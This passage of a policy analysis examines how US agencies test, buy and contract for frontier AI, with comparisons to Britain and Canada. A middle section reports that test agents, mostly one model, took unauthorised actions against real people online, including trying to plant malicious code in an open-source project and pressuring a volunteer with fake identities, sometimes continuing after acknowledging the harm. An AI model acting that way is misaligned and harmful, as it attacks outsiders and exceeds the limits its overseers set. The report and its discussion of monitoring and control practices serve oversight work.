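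The information security law doesn't apply to the tenant either, unless the company runs a system for the government. OMB's memorandum covers agencies' own use of AI. So a company could train a model with dangerous abilities on a nuclear weapons laboratory's land, and the only review required of the landlord might cover the cooling water and not the model.

An agency can require more through a lease. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure directed agencies to make companies on federal sites work with the government's AI testing institute, so that the institute could assess the national security risks of models there. The July order revoked it. An agency could still negotiate a similar condition, but it is no longer instructed to, and the companies can build elsewhere.

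### Models that developers hand over for testing

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the government's main arrangement for seeing models early. The President signed it on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to do two things with help from other agencies.

They had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, which NSA's director uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the public release may be much later.

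The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons, or at evading its operators, wouldn't qualify on that ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards protecting AI from outside threats. It also notes that the order provided no new funding and didn't define "covered frontier model".

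The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This doesn't rule out compulsion, because it leaves the government's other powers in place. In June the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to suspend access to them, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the shutdown at nineteen days and thinks developers probably complied with the reviews because resisting would have hurt them more. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor might feel it had little choice about taking part in the reviews.

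CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that NSA's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report based on unnamed sources, says that models under review will be kept in secure environments and that open-source models are exempt.

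### What binds the agency that holds the model

The developer can withdraw, at least on paper. The agency has firmer obligations once it has the model, but most of them protect the developer. The order makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can be fired and imprisoned. The agency's computers also need a security authorisation, and any that are national security systems must meet the stricter rules in NSPM-12.

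The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could create a target for attackers. An attacker who broke into the NSA's test system might find the unreleased work of several competing laboratories.

Duties towards everyone else are much more limited. NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that the AI they "adopt" is controllable, but it isn't clear that an agency has adopted a model it borrows for 30 days to see how dangerous it is. OMB's minimum practices seldom apply, because a test normally leads only to a report. The order's "use" requirements could limit what testers do with a model, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those requirements limit anything beyond commercial misuse.

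The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* raises the related objection that the order lets the same body set the standard and verify which models meet it. Without outside experts, nobody can catch that body's errors. This objection concerns the accuracy of the assessments. The danger of the tests themselves got less attention until the summer, when a British testing body lost control of some of the tests.

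### The UK institute's tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. Developers give it access through voluntary agreements. In late July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents attempt a security challenge on each. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five of the 43 Mythos runs included such an action, though one agent took most of the actions during one long effort.

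In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, and there was no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

AISI gave agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. Both were common practice. AISI had judged the risk an acceptable trade-off for earlier generations of models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because testers hadn't previously thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the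 agent to treat going beyond its instructions as the only way to succeed.

The institute's own systems were unharmed, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's other computers. A reviewer who asked only about the confidentiality, integrity and availability of those computers would have found little wrong, even while an agent running on them was trying to compromise someone else's software.

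AISI's security team found the problem through general monitoring. On 28 July, up to three days after the problem began, the team noticed strange traffic leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The usual American rule of blocking unapproved connections might have prevented much of the problem. It might also have made no difference, because an official who wanted a realistic test could have approved open access, as AISI did.

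AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it then made with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access in each case instead of treating it as the default. By 1 October AISI was able to resume most of its testing.

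At first, AISI couldn't say whether the agents had understood that their targets were real. Follow-up experiments published on 23 October made misunderstanding a less convincing explanation. Researchers replayed the episode and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often agreed that going ahead would do harm but went ahead anyway, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, Kumari reports.

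Anthropic says that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and AISI stresses that the public can't buy the models in the form it tested. Both points should reassure ordinary customers, but they are less reassuring for a testing agency, which deliberately switches the safeguards off and has to supply its own monitoring.

### Voluntary rules for testers

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target, from a "control incident", where an AI agent is the source. A control incident involves significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. Actions by an agent that an outsider has tricked with hidden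 instructions don't count, because somebody instructed them.

The practices would have addressed most of what went wrong in London. Testers should allow only approved connections, watch agents in real time and be able to shut them down automatically. They should assess the risks before a test and start only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied. After an incident, they should tell the people affected and check that the new controls would have prevented the incident.

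One assessment can cover several runs, which is sensible when a tester repeats the same task hundreds of times. But a tester who kept relying on that assessment after a new model arrived could repeat AISI's mistake.

The practices are voluntary, even for the agencies that wrote them. According to the article in the National Law Review, they will probably become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable, and a company that ignored them might well be in a weaker position in court. A federal agency is better protected, because optional advice isn't the kind of specific instruction that would support a compensation claim against the government.

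NIST's own testing centre may have trouble following the advice. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report in El Comercio. It has lost staff, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the centre to report to it informally.

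AISI chose to publish its account within weeks, but CAISSI would have no clear duty to tell the public. US agencies must report major security incidents to Congress, though it is unclear whether a test that harmed only outsiders would count.

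## Can a purchase contract supply the duty that the statute omits?

A contract can supply part of the missing duty. It can require a developer to hand over safety documents, allow government tests and warn the buyer when a model's safeguards weaken, even if no statute mentions the danger. But it does little to make the agency read the documents or run the tests, since most safety terms in federal AI contracts bind the seller and are optional for the agency.

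OMB tells all agencies what their AI contracts must contain, and GSA writes a standard clause for the contracts it runs. In June 2026 the President added terms for military and intelligence AI, after a public fight over whether a developer could limit how the defence department used its model.

### What OMB tells buyers to put in a contract

M-25-22, OMB's memorandum on buying AI, covers solicitations issued from 30 September 2025 and older contracts that an agency renews after that date. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, sets out what agencies must do at each stage:

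- Before asking for offers, a team with different kinds of expertise lists the likely risks, and the agency judges whether any use will probably be high-impact.
- When comparing offers, the agency tests the products "to the greatest extent practicable" and looks for risks it had missed.
- The contract must let the agency regularly evaluate the system's "performance, risks, and effectiveness", for example every quarter.
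- For high-impact uses, the contract must also ensure compliance with the seven minimum practices.

Under the testing terms, an agency that runs its own evaluation must choose its own test data. The data must resemble the data in real use, and preferably the seller can't see it. These conditions make it harder for a seller to prepare a model for the test. The seller must provide enough access and time. An agency may let the seller do the testing, but it must watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

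OMB is less strict about changes to the model. It only encourages agencies to require a seller to correct unacceptable behaviour, or to go back to the old version if a new one performs worse. It says agencies should "consider" asking for notice of new features. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so these optional terms may matter more than the test before the purchase.

The evaluation term doesn't state any limit on the "risks" it covers, so a benefits office could use it to check whether Astra attacks other networks while repairing software. But the only risks that Vought tells agencies to consider throughout the process are those to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. M-25-22 also exempts AI bought for research, unless the research is meant to develop a particular application for the agency. A national laboratory that buys a model to help with fusion research would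 probably not have to follow the memo.

In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which carries out the presidential order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memo requires contracts for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to address two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

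Safety isn't one of the two principles, but some of the required documents cover it. Agencies must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy and for its model, system or data cards, which often describe the risks the developer found and what it did about them. A benefits office that wanted Astra would have to request documents that presumably mention the model's Critical rating, but would only have to check them for compliance with the two principles. A footnote allows agencies to use the documents more widely when comparing offers, if the solicitation includes a relevant factor. An officer who wants to pay more for a safer model could get much of the evidence this way.

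OMB has adopted some protections against bias that it hasn't adopted for safety. M-26-04 applies to every LLM an agency buys, regardless of use, while the minimum practices depend on the use. For example, the contract for a chatbot that only drafts newsletters must include terms on neutrality, but it needs no term specifically about the chatbot's ability to break into networks. Agencies should also label the bias requirements "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to end the contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation.

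Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Under the memorandum, agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB renews it. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them.

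### Anthropic and the defence department

A contract can also limit the buyer. In July 2025 the defence department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first frontier model on the department's classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person taking part.

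The dispute over these limits developed quickly in early 2026:

- On 9 January, Defence Secretary Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts within 180 days.
- On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The department's ultimatum, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes it, was that the Pentagon must be able to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused.
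- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the defence department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. GSA took Anthropic off its Multiple Award Schedule.
- In early March the department made the designation formal under two statutes. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in a federal trial court in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit, because the two statutes send challenges to different courts.

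Congress wrote the supply-chain statutes mainly to stop adversaries from sabotaging or secretly altering equipment that the government buys. Applying them to an American company that had openly refused a contract term was unusual.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the President's order and one of the two designations. She found that Anthropic would probably prove that the government had punished it for its public criticism. She didn't require the department to keep buying Claude. On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing military purchases during an armed conflict. They also agreed to hear the case quickly.

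Both rulings applied only while the lawsuits continued, so neither finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully. For a time, Anthropic remained shut out of defence contracts but could sell to other agencies. Within three weeks of Lin's decision, OMB was preparing to let Cabinet departments use Mythos, and by late October GSA was advertising its discount on Claude.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't turn its two limits into law. The department can decline to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. The lawsuits were about whether it could also punish the company.

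### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument was that voters choose the President and Congress makes the law, so a company that sells software shouldn't have a veto over a military operation. Defence officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons with no human involvement, and that law and policy already dealt with both. They also said that a commander can't stop to ask a supplier whether a use is acceptable, and that a department with five suppliers could end up with five sets of limits. In court, the government's lawyers added that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation.

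Anthropic replied that the law hadn't caught up with the technology. Agencies can already buy some commercial data about people, such as records of where their phones have been, without a warrant. Combining these records by hand would take an official a long time, but a model could assemble them into profiles of millions of people. On weapons, the company argued that current models weren't reliable enough to choose targets alone. It also considered itself free to decide what it sold, since the department could go to a competitor.

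If existing law clearly forbade both uses, the department could have accepted Anthropic's limits and given up almost nothing except the principle. But the law on commercial data is far from clear, and the limits on autonomous weapons come largely from a directive that the defence secretary can rewrite. An "any lawful use" term permits whatever the law does not forbid, so it leaves the decision to the buyer where Congress has not legislated.

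Still, a developer's policy isn't a good substitute for law. Anthropic's managers are unelected and could change their minds next year. Competition also weakens such limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of 27 February. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement still excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Critics questioned how much these exclusions added to existing law, and OpenAI soon negotiated clearer wording on surveillance. The public therefore had to rely on two companies and one department to settle a question, mostly in private, that Congress could have answered.

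### GSA's clause from March to October

On 6 March, a week after the President's order, GSA published draft clause 552.239-7001 for AI contracts. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) argues that GSA was turning the Pentagon's demand to one company into a standard term for every company.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) supports this. The seller grants the government an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, and the system "must not refuse" to produce output because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". Holland & Knight (2026) point out that this does not require anyone to retrain a model.

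The exception for retraining would have treated safeguards inconsistently. A model can refuse a dangerous request because of its training, or a separate filter can block the request before the model answers. The developer could have kept the trained refusals but might have had to switch off the filters, even if both existed to prevent the same cyberattack. The draft also required sellers to report changes that weakened safety guardrails, so a company could have had to report removing a safeguard that the same draft required it to remove.

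Mondaq calls the terms take-it-or-leave-it. Existing sellers would have had 60 days to accept them and could have lost the contract if they didn't, according to National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026). But the draft let an agency and a seller change the licence paragraph, including the ban on refusals, for an individual order, so an agency could have kept a developer's safeguards if it wanted to. The draft didn't allow such changes to the paragraphs on human oversight and government testing.

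On 17 June, GSA published a new draft with a narrower title about safeguarding data in LLMs (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). GSA had pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower version but still wanted it phased in, with lighter duties (PSC, 2026).

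GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The table compares the March draft with the final version as FedScoop, MeriTalk, Mondaq and Legal 500 describe it.

| Subject | March draft | Clause in force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Any lawful Government purpose" | A licence to use the model, apparently without the old wording |
| Refusals | None based on the seller's or developer's discretionary policies | Apparently no ban |
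| Human oversight | A means to oversee the system, intervene and trace its steps | "Commercially reasonable means" to do the same |
| Government testing | Allowed at any time, including for safety | Still allowed, including for safety |
| Suspension | Until performance problems are solved | "At any time" |
| Security incidents | Notice within 72 hours of any confirmed or suspected incident | Notice within 72 hours if government data may be affected |
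| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days, if the change is material |

The first two rows need some caution. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says that the government gets a licence but not what it may use the model for. Neither it nor the detailed accounts in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk mention the "any lawful" wording or a ban on refusals. Both terms had drawn strong objections in March, so it would be surprising if GSA had restored them without anyone remarking on it.

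According to Mondaq (2026), the clause overrides a seller's commercial agreements where they conflict with it. A developer that wants to forbid a particular use therefore can't safely rely on its ordinary terms of service, and would do better to negotiate the limit openly.

### What the final clause does for safety

The seven-day notice is probably the most useful safety term. A seller must tell the government about a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. If a developer relaxed Astra's protections against cyberattacks, a benefits office would learn about it soon, though possibly only after the change. According to Legal 500, the seller must normally give 30 days' warning before it adds or replaces a model, which leaves time for new tests.

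The oversight term would help an office that uses a coding agent. When a system works through several steps, it must let the government see a summary of the steps it records. Staff could then see that an agent had connected to an outside network, if the system recorded the connection. The seller doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

The incident term is weaker than in GSA's March draft. The draft relied on a statutory definition that covers threats to "an information system" and violations of law, so an agent's attack on a hospital's network would arguably have counted. The final version covers incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, so the same attack might not count if it didn't affect the office's own files. The seller must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it, but it isn't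 clear that attacking an outsider would violate any of the clause's terms.

The clause applies when LLM functionality is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. FedScoop reports that it expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI. This may close part of the gap that M-25-22 leaves for built-in AI. But the clause usually doesn't cover a contractor that uses a coding agent on its own systems if the government doesn't receive or use the agent.

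### The right to test, and GSA's tests of Grok

GSA "reserves the right" to run automated assessments of a model for safety, bias and truthfulness. The seller has to permit them, but the clause doesn't require GSA or the customer agency to run them or to act on bad results. GSA's experience with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, illustrates how much a bad result can matter.

GSA was preparing to offer Grok in the summer of 2025. In July the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and GSA left xAI out of the deals it announced in August. FedScoop reported that when GSA listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that month, its purchasing chief named truthfulness, accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias as the aims. Later in August, Wired reported an internal email in which he told staff to put Grok back on the schedule quickly, on White House instructions. In September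 GSA announced a deal for Grok at 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that GSA's tests had found Grok too ready to agree with users and too easy to manipulate with faulty or biased data. It also reported that the head of GSA had raised safety concerns with White House officials. That same month the defence department reached an agreement to use Grok on classified systems.

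The published accounts don't show how much the tests influenced any particular decision. The tests didn't stop GSA from selling Grok, since the deal was already in place and remained available, and America.gov has used Grok since September 2026. xAI may have fixed some of the problems in later versions, and a model that flatters people in a test can still be adequate for a narrow job. But a legal duty to resolve safety concerns before a sale would have required GSA to record why it was satisfied. A contract that merely allows testing lets officials sell a model even if they dislike the results of a careful test.

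### What NSPM-11 adds to military contracts

NSPM-11 addresses the argument that Anthropic might switch off its model. In it, the White House directed agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* takes this to mean that a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own. Safety is a good reason for such a rule, because a model that stops working during an operation could get people killed. An enemy could also use a supplier's remote access to cause the same failure.

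The rule can also make systems less safe. The developer usually knows the model best and may be the first to discover a dangerous fault. If it needs approval to disable or change the system, the safety of the people at risk depends on how quickly an official responds. A filter that blocks certain requests could also count as a way to "prevent use". The memorandum separately requires AI to be controllable, but it gives that control to the agency, which may have less expertise than the developer. A sensible contract would name an official who can approve an urgent fix at any hour, but NSPM-11 doesn't require contracts to do this.

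The White House also ordered agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The order covers subcontractors too. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as testing or sharing information about threats, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reads the termination order as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

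As written, it could also reach other companies. The policies include making AI reliable and controllable, and not using it for unlawful surveillance, so an agency could drop a developer that kept supplying models that couldn't be controlled. But the order came three months after the Anthropic dispute, and every developer will have understood that proposing limits is more likely to lose it a contract than supplying such models. That may discourage companies from proposing any limits.

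An agency can end almost any federal contract "for convenience", without showing that the seller did anything wrong, if it pays for the work done and certain other costs. Ending one "for default" is more serious for the seller, and a court can review whether the seller defaulted. Refusing to offer a new term for future work would normally not breach the existing contract.

### What the contract leaves to the agency

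Suppose the benefits office buys Astra through GSA, never opens the system card, never runs a test and ignores a notice about weaker safeguards. The office has probably not broken the contract, because the contract's safety terms exist for its own protection and it can choose not to use them. It may have violated M-25-22 or, for a high-impact use, M-25-21. Those duties come from OMB, and even perfect safety terms in the contract don't make OMB more likely to enforce them.

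The terms can also change quickly. GSA adopted its clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its own purchasing regulation. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that one official, Senior Procurement Executive Jeffrey Koses, signed the memo. The deviation will remain policy until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. GSA did take two rounds of public comments and received over 75 in the summer, but Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that the March comment period was outside the traditional rulemaking process and originally lasted only two weeks.

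In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, people disagree about whether this was the right way to do it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had no objection, because the government had gone too long without protections and GSA had clearly used the comments. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought GSA should have completed the rulemaking first. Tillipman is right that waiting would have left agencies with less protection in the meantime. The cost is that a later official can remove the safety terms from new contracts as easily as Koses added them. (GSA can't so easily rewrite a signed contract, because the seller normally has to agree, but an agency that wants less from a seller will rarely meet resistance.)

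Members of the public have almost no rights under the contract. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the federal health department that capped the prices some clinics paid. A county that ran such clinics sued the manufacturers for alleged overcharging. The Supreme Court ruled against the county because the agreements merely restated duties in a statute that Congress had left the department to enforce. Courts allow outsiders to sue on a government contract only if the parties clearly meant to give them that right. GSA's clause shows no such intent toward a claimant whose pension depends on a model or a hospital that fears an attack from one.

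An insider may have more success under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and keep part of the money recovered. Mondaq warns that OMB's description of its bias requirements as "material" could expose sellers to such suits, with triple damages. An engineer who knew that a developer had lied about its safety tests could also try suing under the Act, but would have to show that safety mattered to the government's decision to pay. That would be much easier if the agency had asked for the tests in the solicitation and made the results a condition of payment.

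## How do other governments bind their agencies?

Britain, Canada, the European Union and Australia all require public bodies to carry out some check on the automated systems they use. Britain and the EU do this through legislation, which a new minister can't cancel with a memo. Canada and Australia rely on administrative policies that resemble OMB's memoranda. None of the four clearly requires an agency to find out what a frontier model could do beyond the agency's intended use.

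| | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Who is exempt | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: equality duty | Almost any public function | The public body | Intelligence agencies, Parliament, courts acting as courts | People affected, through judicial review; the equality regulator |
| Canada: directive on automated decisions | Automating any part of an administrative decision | The department, plus outside experts from Level II | The tax agency, armed forces, national security systems, research | The Treasury Board |
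| EU: Article 27 of the AI Act | A public body's first use of a listed high-risk system | The public body, which must notify a regulator | Uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | National regulators, from December 2027 |
| Australia: AI policy | Uses that could do real harm or materially influence decisions, among others | The agency | The defence portfolio and intelligence community | Nobody outside government |

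### Britain: the duty to find out

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It is an overlay statute, so it applies to police forces and benefits offices whatever their own statutes provide. Like NEPA, it controls how a body makes a decision but not what it decides. Parliament created the original version after an inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police.

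The main court case on AI began with a police test of facial recognition. From 2017, South Wales Police mounted cameras on vans and poles at public events, and software compared every passing face with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. The software gave each comparison a similarity score and raised an alert if the score was high enough. An officer looked at both pictures before anyone approached the person. If there was no match, the system deleted the person's facial data immediately. The system may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments.

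Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said police facial recognition cameras had captured his image on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition three months later. He lost in the lower court in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

The equality ground is the most relevant to AI in general. Facial recognition software can make more mistakes with some groups than with others, often because its developer trained it on too few of their faces. South Wales Police had never checked whether its software had this problem. It offered the court three answers:

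- **An officer reviewed every alert.** The judges replied that people also misidentify strangers, and that a human check at the end doesn't show that the force had asked about bias at the start.
- **One of its officers had looked at the results and seen no bias.** Of 290 alerts, 208 were wrong, including 66% of those for men and 82% of those for women. (Many of the wrong alerts for women came from two watchlist faces that were unusually generic.) About 98% of both the right and the wrong alerts involved white people. But nobody knew the race or sex of the people who had walked past without an alert, so these figures couldn't show how often the software failed for each group.
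- **The manufacturer had taken care over its training data.** A manager from the company said that it contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. The force got this statement only after Bridges had sued.

The court held that the force had broken the law because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through an independent test, that the software was not biased. There was no evidence that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The judges understood why a company would keep its training data secret, but the force's duty was "non-delegable", so it could not rely on the company's assurances. They also held that the duty applies to trial deployments, and suggested that information may matter even more before and during a trial than afterwards.

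The ruling is stricter than OMB's rules on two of these points. OMB's rules exempt some pilots and can exempt a tool from review when an official makes the decision. The ruling's reasoning would also apply to frontier AI, since developers keep most details of their training data secret.

Bridges won on privacy too, because the force had left its officers too much discretion over when to use the system and whom to look for, as Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition R Bridges v CC South Wales* explains. Both sides agreed that a declaration of unlawfulness was a sufficient remedy, and the force could resume using the technology once it had fixed the problems.

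The ruling did lead to a proper test of the software. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police commissioned it from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which reported in 2023. At the threshold the forces were using, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups. At lower thresholds, the software made more false matches for Black people. The police could not have learned this from their own alerts, and it gave them a reason to keep the threshold high.

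Compliance elsewhere has been worse. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of a different algorithm, which police used to search a national database of photographs. At one setting it returned false matches for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had earlier ordered a stricter setting that reduced the gap, then reversed the order after forces complained of fewer leads. A body that knowingly keeps a biased system can still argue that it had "due regard", although it would need good reasons.

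The duty is also limited to equality. A British benefits office that used Astra would have to find out whether the model treated disabled claimants worse than others. The duty would not cover the risk that the model might attack a hospital's network, unless the harm fell unequally on a protected group. British courts also expect officials to make reasonable inquiries before any decision, but usually let the officials judge how much inquiry is reasonable.

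Parliament hasn't passed a general AI statute that would fill this gap, and the Procurement Act 2023 doesn't fill it. The act, in force since February 2025, requires public buyers to have regard to value for money, public benefit, openness and integrity. It also changed the test for choosing an offer from "most economically advantageous" to "most advantageous". A buyer can therefore make safety a condition or pay more for it, with less need than GSA to present it as a saving, but the act doesn't require a buyer to do either.

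The act covers many military purchases and gives defence buyers extra flexibility, such as the ability to change a contract without a new competition when they need to keep up with new technology. The intelligence agencies are outside the act, and other bodies may exempt a contract when national security requires it. A supplier that loses money because a buyer broke the rules can sue, but the act gives a benefits claimant no similar right.

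Britain also has a public register of algorithms for central government, based on policy rather than statute. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held just 33 records, almost a year after the government had made it mandatory for departments.

### Canada: a questionnaire that sets the safeguards

Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive applies when a system helps with an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes software that summarises a client's information for an officer who then decides. OMB's high-impact test, by contrast, requires the system to be the principal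 basis for the decision. The résumé summaries that OPM expects to escape stricter review in the United States could easily fall within the Canadian directive.

The directive applies whether or not a system counts as AI. It covers simple rules written by people if they replace or assist someone's judgement, but not a program that only applies a clear legal rule such as a minimum age. It also covers pilot projects once their results affect real people.

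A Canadian government department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it puts a system into use, and must publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps taken to reduce it. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. The final percentage puts the system in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact, and the level determines which safeguards apply.

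One published assessment covers a model for Canada's employment insurance programme, which has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year because employers send in new information. The department trained the model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. Staff could then close the cases where the model predicted no change and spend their time on the others.

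In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department scored the system at 30 points. It used an older questionnaire with a maximum of 126, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, so the result was about 24%, just inside Level I. It earned 29 of the 46 points for reducing risk, too few for the deduction. The table gives the main requirements that the system would have faced at each level, from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. (The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen the responsibility of senior officials.)

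| Level | Approximate points out of 126 | Outside review | Notice to clients | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 32 | None | None | The system may decide | None |
| II | 33 to 63 | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | The system may decide | None |
| III | 64 to 95 | At least one expert | Notice and published documentation | A person must decide | The department's top official |
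| IV | 96 or more | At least two experts | Notice and published documentation | A person must decide | The Treasury Board |

On the form, the department answered no to whether the claimants were "particularly vulnerable", although many of them had lost their jobs. A yes would have added three points, bringing the total to 33 and moving the system to Level II. The department would then have had to consult an outside expert and tell claimants about the system. At Level III, a person would also have had to make the final decision on every case, which would have removed much of the reason for using the model.

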